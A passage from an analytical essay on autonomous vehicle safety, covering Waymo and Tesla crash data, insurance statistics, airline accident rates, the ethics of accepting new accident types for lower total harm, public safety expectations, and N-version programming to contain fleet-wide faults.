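Insurance claims offer evidence that does not depend on whether anybody called the police. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that other people made nine property damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo over that distance. At the rate of the general driving population, there would have been about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims.

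Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment. The reductions in claims were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. People usually make liability claims against whoever they think caused the crash, so the low numbers suggest that Waymo's cars seldom cause crashes, although two injury claims are few to base a percentage on.

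In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, Washington (2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, wants more data before its members price automated miles differently from human ones. It wants credible data on how often losses occur, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. A robotaxi that crashes less often than a human driver could still be expensive to insure if each minor collision destroys a costly sensor.

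Insurers also need to predict crashes in places where the cars have not yet driven. Jang studied 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, more than 90% of which were in three urban areas. An actuary would estimate the rate in one city as

Estimate = *Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate elsewhere)

where *Z* rises from 0 towards 1 as the city's own record becomes more reliable. For Waymo's cities, Jang calculates values of *Z* between 0.12 and 0.46. More than half of the estimate should therefore come from other places even where Waymo is established, and a new city has no record of its own at all. Software updates make the problem harder, because each one may change the risk, and old miles then become weaker evidence about the current cars.

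### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in the summer of 2025 with safety monitors in the front seat. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported 14 crashes by January 2026. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek estimated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate for human drivers. But a monitor was presumably on board for most of those miles, so the rate mostly reflects supervised automation.

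Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's head of AI said in July that the unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes from May to September, over nearly two million miles, in the company's reports to the federal regulator (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). At least six of those crashes happened before the July statement, so Tesla's claim can be true only if none of them was notable.

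Tesla's driverless cars had 24 crashes in two million miles, or 12 per million. Waymo had about 5.6 per million in the federal reports that Jang studied, but the two sets of reports may not be comparable because the reporting rules changed in June 2025. Comparing Tesla with human drivers is harder because it depends on how many of Tesla's crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. Tesla's rate is 2.6 per million if that share was about 22%, as Teoh and colleagues found for all companies together, and 12 if all 24 crashes were serious enough. The human rate in Austin was 3.48, so Tesla's driverless cars could be a little safer than people or more than three times as likely to crash, and the newsletter's title overstates its evidence.

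Its claim that crashes are growing faster than mileage is also doubtful. There were nine driverless crashes up to the end of July and 15 in the next two months. If Tesla's figure of 380,000 miles and the newsletter's of nearly two million are both right, the crash rate fell from more than 20 per million miles to about nine. But the fleet would have had to expand very quickly to drive that far in ten weeks, and the newsletter gives no source for its mileage, so one of the figures may be wrong.

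Five of the crashes since July 2025 happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of them, the employee was driving because the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and none describes anyone driving the car remotely at the time.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla also put its Cybercab, a car without a fixed steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car's safety (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (2026) adds that four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less. Two others caused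 injuries, but both happened with a test driver on board. A crash rate cannot be calculated without the Cybercab's mileage.

### Which crashes become rarer

Comparing each kind of crash separately can reveal situations in which the automated system does worse than people. The next table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
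|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of every kind listed than human drivers do, but the size of the reduction varies by kind. Rear-end crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of human drivers'. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a car that never hits anything can still be hit from behind. In the earlier data of Teoh and colleagues, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and a Waymo hit the car in front in two. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often than human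 drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

The same data also show that rates based on few crashes can be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the plausible range ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures, which cover five times as many miles, show a rate 86% lower than the human rate, although the two analyses define a crash differently.

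### A comparison that needs no mileage

Most operators keep their mileage private, so Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, asked whether driverless cars have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers, which can be answered without mileage data.

The data on automated vehicles came from 3,773 federal reports up to August 2026. After removing duplicates, crashes in car parks and cases where the automation was not engaged, Jang was left with 2,450 incidents from all companies. The human data came from a national sample of police-recorded crashes, which ends in 2024, so the comparison uses only the 828 automated-vehicle incidents from 2021 to 2024. Between 456 and 576 of these were driverless, depending on whether cars with a remote operator are counted. Leaving those cars out excludes nearly every company except Waymo.

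To match the two sets of crashes, Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the company's description of each crash and assign it to one of the national sample's categories. Jang used two alternative tests to remove scrapes that nobody would report to the police. One required an injury of some severity, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle, and the other kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Jang also restricted the human crashes to the kinds of places where automated vehicles drive, and in one version reweighted them to match more closely. Jang counted a difference only if it appeared under every combination of these choices.

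Two differences passed the test. The share of crashes that involved a turn across the path of oncoming traffic, such as a left turn on an American road, was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56. Both patterns make sense, because misjudging gaps and running off the road while drunk or sleepy are typical human failures.

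A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total without becoming rarer, if other types become more common. But Waymo's mileage-based figures also show the largest reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, so the two methods support each other.

No type of crash was over-represented among driverless cars under every test. At first, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way about twice as large a share. Both results came from treating a tow of any vehicle as a sign of a serious crash. Companies often tow a robotaxi that has little damage but cannot resume driving by itself. The full set of reports includes 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. When Jang counted only tows of the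 other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained, and the share of sideswipes fell to about a third of the human share.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Among human-driven vehicles the two numbers are equal, because each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Driverless cars were also much more likely to be stationary when the crash happened. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of them were stationary, against 6% of human-driven vehicles. This may be because they wait longer, or because they stop where other drivers do not expect it. The crash categories do not distinguish between these explanations.

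The language model is the main source of uncertainty. Its classifications of crash type matched the reports' structured data 74% of the time, and they tended to follow the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang therefore used the recorded damage for the rear-end result. The single-vehicle finding is also fairly robust, because the model's errors overstated how common such crashes were. For turns across oncoming traffic, a check that did not use the model supported the result in most versions, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes.

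Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. In driverless crashes with passengers aboard, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

These categories are too broad to show most of the failures a human operator would have avoided. A robotaxi that hits a towed pickup because it misreads where the pickup is going is counted only as a two-vehicle collision. Many of the faults behind Waymo's recalls caused no collision, and a car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching a child does not appear in crash statistics. The best clue in the data is which vehicle was at fault. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was the main contributor in five and possibly in five more, or about one such crash every five to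 ten million miles. Most crashes that a person would have avoided are probably among those ten, though a good driver sometimes avoids a crash that would have been somebody else's fault.

### Airlines set a much higher standard

IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in about 38.7 million airline flights worldwide in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. That is about one accident per 760,000 flights and one fatal accident per 4.8 million. Nearly all of these flights had two pilots. The accident count excludes the malfunctions that the pilots handled, which NASA researchers estimate at 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

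Such a low rate makes any improvement hard to demonstrate. Pilotless airliners would need to make about 14.5 million flights without a fatal accident before anyone could be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as today's airliners. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would take about 50 years to do this. By the same calculation, a robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it matched Waymo's human benchmark, a distance Waymo was covering every seven weeks in late 2025.

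Showing that pilotless aircraft had halved the rate would take even longer. Researchers would need roughly 100 million flights, or two and a half years of all the world's airline traffic, to have about a four in five chance of detecting that improvement.

### Washington and LaGuardia

Human control still fails in ways that automation might prevent. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft and was the deadliest air accident in the United States since 2001. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would stay clear of it.

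The NTSB blamed overreliance on pilots looking out for other aircraft, but it also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach. The helicopter was flying above the route's 200-foot limit, and one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. The FAA had this data but did not move the route.

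The jet's automated collision avoidance system issued a traffic alert about 19 seconds before the impact, but it does not issue climb or descent instructions near the ground. An automated air traffic system that kept all aircraft a fixed distance apart would probably have prevented the collision, as would a rule against using that helicopter route during landings on that runway.

On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The controller had cleared the truck to cross, then told its driver to stop, but too late. According to the NTSB's early findings, the truck had no transponder to report its position, and the airport's ground surveillance system gave no alert.

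A computer that assigned the runway to one vehicle at a time would not have cleared the truck and the jet together. Railway signals have applied that rule to trains since the nineteenth century, and an airport could apply it while keeping its controllers. Both accidents are good evidence that people make fatal mistakes when safety depends on one person's attention, but weaker evidence for removing the operators, because better procedures and equipment could have saved the same lives without removing them.

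### Why miles say little about fleet-wide disasters

These comparisons all treat crashes as separate events. For a fleet-wide disaster, in which a shared fault injures people in many vehicles at once, each day of operation counts as only one trial, as in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles. The rule of thumb used there, 3/*n*, comes from a short calculation.

Suppose such a disaster has the same probability *p* on each day, and the fleet has operated for *n* days without one. The chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

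(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Five years of operation is 1,825 days, so the limit is 3/1,825 a day, or about one disaster every 608 days. In the table, each car drives 150 miles a day and the fleet has had no crash of the kind in question.

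| Cars in the fleet | Miles in five years | Limit for crashes of single cars | Limit for fleet-wide disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 million | 1 in 9 million miles | 1 in 608 days |
| 4,000 | 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million miles | 1 in 608 days |
| 100,000 | 27 billion | 1 in 9 billion miles | 1 in 608 days |

With a thousand times as many cars, a company can establish an upper bound on the rate of individual crashes that is a thousand times lower, but it learns nothing more about how often a failure would affect all the cars at once. To show with the same confidence that such failures happen less than once in 50 years, it would have to operate for 150 years without one.

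The limit is a worst case, and the true risk may be far smaller, but it is large enough to matter compared with the benefits that companies have measured. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Five years without a disaster cannot rule out a rate of one every 608 days, or three in five years. If each disaster caused 19 serious-injury crashes, three of them would cancel out the entire reduction.

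Even 1,825 days may overstate the evidence. A day when Waymo had a few hundred cars in one city is a poor test of a shared fault in several thousand cars across many cities. The last major software update may also have introduced a new fault, and if only the 90 days since then count, the upper limit is one disaster every 30 days. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but the crash record is too short to show that it is lower. That evidence has to come from the system's design and testing, or from smaller incidents such as the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco.

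## Whether fewer accidents overall can justify new ones

Even a perfect crash record would not settle whether full automation should replace human operators, because people also disagree about what the record would have to show. The usual argument for replacing them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Full automation would cause less total harm than human operation.
2. Total harm is what should decide the matter.
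3. Waiting costs lives.
4. Society should therefore adopt full automation, even though some people will die in accidents that an operator would have avoided.

The first premise is empirical. It seems to hold for injuries in the places where Waymo operates, but nobody has shown that it holds for road deaths or for airliners. If it does hold, many lives are at stake. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system" that people have come to see as normal, and cites 39,254 American road deaths in 2024 and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025.

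### What waiting costs

The best-known case for not waiting is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They compared a policy that lets people buy automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In simplified form, their model calculates each year's road deaths as

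Deaths = *M* · [*s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *h*]

where *M* is the number of miles driven, *s* is the share driven by automated cars, and *a* and *h* are the deaths per mile in automated and human driving.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates deaths from quantities the user chooses and does not predict those quantities itself. The user sets how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older automated cars can be upgraded.

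Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

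In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Waiting does not save more lives in the long term in any scenario. It comes close to saving as many only when cars improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible because the software learns from miles on the road.

Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would save few lives by themselves. If they drove 5% of American miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 185 of some 37,000 deaths a year. If they were 90% safer, they would prevent about 1,665. An early launch would therefore save lives mainly by putting safer cars, and more of them, on the road sooner.

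Experience since 2017 has weakened the assumption about learning. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million driverless miles, less than a hundredth of 1% of the about 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, yet they already have 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark. So a company can apparently get most of the way to "nearly perfect" with a few thousand cars, at least for injuries and in the cities it has chosen. Waiting for a 75% improvement would then cause fewer deaths than RAND estimated. But if a fleet has already passed that mark, there is also less reason to keep waiting.

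Extra travel can also cancel a small gain in safety. If cars that are 10% safer lead their owners to travel 15% more, deaths rise by 3.5%. If the cars were 82% safer, travel would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Koopman, recommends counting deaths per head of population instead of per mile, partly because cheap robotaxis may attract people from buses and trains, which are safer than cars.

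Kalra thought the right time to put automated cars on sale probably lay somewhere between "just better" than the average driver and "nearly perfect". She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

### The German ethics commission

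A year earlier, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had gone further, suggesting that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save lives if early use improved them fast enough. Suppose such cars caused 185 extra deaths a year for five years, or 925 in all, but a fleet that drives half of all miles and is 90% safer than human drivers arrived one year sooner as a result. That extra year would save about 16,650 lives. Total deaths would be much lower, but 925 people would have died to improve software that benefits others.

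Later in 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving, chaired by a former constitutional judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), would not allow RAND's bargain. It requires "a positive balance of risks", meaning that automated systems are acceptable only if they promise less harm than human driving. Under its rules, if the balance is positive, dangers that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

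The commission thought introducing such systems might even be a moral duty, but it did not think safety alone could justify forcing people to use them. Its answer therefore supports allowing full automation more than requiring it. It left open how much safer the machines should be.

It also put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and refused to offset one victim against another. That seems to conflict with approving a technology that will kill some people. The commission addressed this by comparing the programming of cars to minimise the number of victims with vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and at that stage it lowers the risk for everyone, including them.

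The same reasoning applies to failures that a human operator would have avoided. A pedestrian who dies because a robotaxi misread a scene might have lived if a person had been driving. But if robotaxis had made her less likely to die on the road that year, she had a reason to want them there. This defence requires each person's risk to fall, but it doesn't assume that only total harm matters. The commission wanted risk to fall for every road user "in equal measure", which is probably too strict, since it would rule out seat belts, which do nothing for pedestrians. The comparison with vaccination requires only that nobody's risk rises.

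### When the risk moves to other people

Total deaths can fall even if some people's risk rises. Suppose nine in ten drivers are careful and have a 5 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, while the tenth is reckless and has a 55 in 100,000 chance. The average risk is 10 in 100,000. If automation gives every driver a risk of 7 in 100,000, deaths fall by 30%, but careful drivers become 40% more likely to die in a crash.

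One reply is that careful drivers could keep driving. They would even gain if reckless drivers switched to automated cars, because some careful drivers die when reckless ones hit them. Pedestrians have no such choice. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians who cannot afford to ride. Total deaths would fall, but he doubts that people would or should accept the result. He proposes separate requirements, including fewer deaths overall and no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, so that a good score on one cannot make up for failing another.

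Defenders of the net-harm argument can answer that today's distribution of risk doesn't deserve special protection. Nobody chose it, and under it drunk drivers kill pedestrians who did nothing wrong. On this view, keeping it because a change would harm different people means letting more people die.

Philosophers have found it difficult to say who may be exposed to a new risk. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk of death, nobody could drive. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* considers a probability limit below which such a right no longer applies, but notes that nobody has proposed a credible way to set one. Another view is that the right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. Ordinary traffic arguably meets this condition, because pedestrians also depend on ambulances and deliveries, but Koopman's imagined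 robotaxis probably would not.

Designers also have some control over who bears the risk. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, points out that they can build in principles for distributing it beforehand, whereas people can usually only judge a human driver's split-second decision afterwards. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) adds that companies will mostly do this through how the software learns rather than by writing a rule for each situation. When *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared ways of planning a car's movements, balancing the risks of all road users protected people outside the car and reduced total risk the most, although the car itself took on slightly more. Waymo's record so far does not suggest that risk has shifted towards pedestrians, since its cars have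 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than its human benchmark.

### One disaster or many separate deaths

Suppose one transport system kills 1,000 people a year in separate crashes, and another kills 10,000 people in a single day once every ten years. The totals are the same, but many people would find the second system worse. A disaster on that scale would overwhelm hospitals and could destroy whole families or towns. Frightened survivors might go back to driving themselves, which could kill more people.

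These effects are all harms, so a defender of the net-harm argument can add them to the total. The remaining idea, that a death counts for more when many others happen at the same time, would be hard to explain to the family of someone who died alone. Analysts who want to include it anyway can count an accident with *n* deaths as *n*ᵏ deaths, with *k* greater than 1. If *k* is 1.1, the 10,000 deaths count as about 25,000.

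The German commission did not quantify the risk of large failures, but it considered automated driving justifiable only if attacks or weaknesses in the system could not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". It also accepted that modern societies already depend on fallible technical systems for food, health care and energy, and that this dependence can be justified as long as the risks are low.

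### Who answers for a death

After a fatal crash, a court can usually ask whether a particular driver was careless. If a robotaxi kills someone, the cause may be software that hundreds of engineers worked on for years, none of whom did anything obviously wrong. The commission wanted accountability to pass from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on roads and rules. But it also compared automated driving to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates incorrectly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected. By the same reasoning, no one would be held accountable for some deaths caused by automated driving.

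A company is often easier to hold to account than a driver, because it has money and records, and a regulator can take its whole fleet off the road. In the Cruise accident, the driver of the Nissan fled. Governments could also make companies compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. Always having somebody to blame would be a poor reason to keep human drivers if more people died as a result.

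Koopman thinks assigning blame mainly determines who pays, and that it is more useful to ask whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash. He would still require automated vehicles not to behave in ways that could lose a human driver their licence. This rule is hard to apply because thousands of cars have, in effect, the same driver. A person cited 12 times in two months for passing school buses would probably lose their licence, but Waymo's 12 citations were spread over about 3,000 cars, or one for every 250. The lack of a driver who can be held responsible is a good reason to settle liability before adopting full automation, but not a strong reason to reject it.

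### How much safer people want the machines to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half the participants answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's early-launch scenario introduces the cars.

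One reason may be that people overrate their own driving. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves highly also wanted the car to be safer. The researchers tested this explanation in a later experiment by telling half of 1,925 people that most people wrongly think they are better than average. Participants who heard this put themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers instead of the 73rd. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not measurably less from self-driving cars. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

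People may also react more strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants chose between a vaccine that failed 2% of the time and one that failed only 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Many chose the first, although the second left them safer overall. This preference would make people much less willing to accept any technology that prevents many accidents but causes a few new ones.

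*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) used a less direct method in China and South Korea. The Chinese answers came from an earlier survey reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). Each participant judged a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, for either self-driving or human-driven cars. The researchers then compared the risks that the same share of people would accept for each kind of car.

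| Harm | How many times as safe, South Korea | How many times as safe, China |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Waymo's injury figures suggest it is about 5.6 times as safe as its human benchmark, which would satisfy these demands for injuries. But people's stated limits are a poor guide to the risks they will tolerate. Half of the South Koreans would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, yet the real rate on the roads they already used was more than eight times as high.

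In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, students read that a taxi driver or a self-driving car had average safety. They were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and lower trust explained this better than fear did. Such distrust can be reasonable. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's safety figures are wrong and that its car is three times as dangerous as a human driver. For that passenger, a car advertised as 10% safer has an expected risk 11% above a human driver's, while the expected risk of a car advertised as 80% safer is still less than half the human level.

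Strict demands can also lead to deaths that automation would have prevented. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would greatly reduce the danger. Surveys of passengers also leave out people outside the car, who did not choose to use it. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 survey in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than drivers did, perhaps because they have more to fear from human driving.

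### Two invented cases

In the first case, automation halves road deaths, but all the remaining victims are pedestrians. In the second, yearly deaths fall by 90%, but once every 50 years a single fault kills as many people as automation saves in ten years.

| Test | Only pedestrians die | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths fall | Passes | Passes |
| Nobody's risk rises | Depends on how many pedestrians die now | Passes if the disaster could strike anyone |
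| No failure shatters public confidence | Probably passes | Fails |
| Four to five times as safe | Fails, at twice as safe | Fails, at 3.6 times as safe |

The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, including about 7,500 pedestrians. If automation halved the total but all 20,000 victims were pedestrians, a pedestrian's risk would be about 2.7 times as high. But in a country with the same total where pedestrians already made up 60% of the victims, their deaths would fall from 24,000 to 20,000, and everybody would be safer. The objection therefore depends on whether more pedestrians would die than before, not just on whether all the victims would be pedestrians.

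In the American version, automation saves about 32,500 people in vehicles and kills about 12,500 more pedestrians. Someone who cares only about totals has to accept this if the alternative is human driving. A third option would be to allow automated cars only on motorways, where there are few pedestrians, which would keep part of the benefit and avoid most of the new deaths. Governments can also save lives while keeping human drivers, for example by requiring speed limiters and alcohol locks. The net-harm argument supports full automation only if automation does better than these alternatives too.

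An example of the second case is a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, where automation reduces them to 100 but the disaster kills 9,000 people. Over 50 years, 14,000 people die with automation, including those killed in the disaster, compared with 50,000 with human driving. Each death in the disaster would have to count for more than five ordinary deaths to make human driving the better choice.

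With the formula *n*ᵏ, that happens once *k* is above about 1.18. At a *k* of 1.15, the formula implies that the country should adopt the system, but that a country with 40 times as many people and deaths should reject it, because its disaster would be 40 times as large. If the larger country split into 40 independent countries with separate systems, each should adopt one. That may be a good argument for keeping the systems separate, but it is odd for a person's death to count for more in a larger country.

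The weak point of this case is the estimate that the disaster would happen once in 50 years. If it happened once in ten years, it would kill as many people as the system saves. By the rule of three, it would take 30 years of operation without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that. Someone who rejects the system may simply doubt the estimate, rather than give extra weight to large disasters. But if the estimate is right, each year of delay leads to 900 more deaths, and ten years of delay would kill as many people as the disaster.

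## Ways to prevent or contain these failures

How often a disaster would strike a whole fleet depends partly on how engineers build the vehicles and how companies run them. They can try to keep a fault from causing any accident, or to keep it from causing more across the fleet after the first.

### Several programs instead of one

Ariane 5's reserve unit failed because it ran the same program as the active one. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write programs for the same task, run them side by side and act on the majority result. If each of three programs fails once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three cases in 100 million.

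*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

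Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst gave the right results in 99% of cases. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

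The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a later NASA experiment that used 20 programs and a process close to the one their critics recommended. A team that included one of those critics found that these programs did not fail independently either.

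The reply also contains good evidence in favour of voting. Single versions in the 1986 experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed on only about one input in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk of a three-version system by a factor of nearly 40.

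Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

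That average is misleading because one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and voting almost eliminated its effect. But the groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. Nearly all of these groups apparently failed on the same inputs, where most of the programs in each group shared a fault. The most common mistake was using a wrong method to find the smallest circle around three points.

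Having different AI models write redundant programs helps a little. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected with independent failures.

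For vehicles that carry people, the difficulty is proving how much voting helps. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that programs fail independently at the reliability such systems need. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 30 billion hours of testing.

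Voting also needs a safe response to disagreement. Two programs controlled the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed, because the aircraft could fly and land without it. Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Voting is less suited to driving, where one program might steer left around a fallen branch and another right. Both would be correct, but a car that averaged the two would hit the branch.

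A company could run one program in half of its fleet and a different program in the other half, so that most faults would affect only half of the vehicles. The radiation fault did not affect Airbus A320s with older software, though nobody had planned this protection. The total number of crashes might not fall, because the company would have two sets of faults to find and half as much experience with each program. But the largest possible disaster would usually be smaller.

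### A simple monitor that can override

Another approach is to let the complex program control the system without trusting it completely. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, Foo says that reliability depends less on diversity than on a simple, dependable core that can keep the critical functions going.

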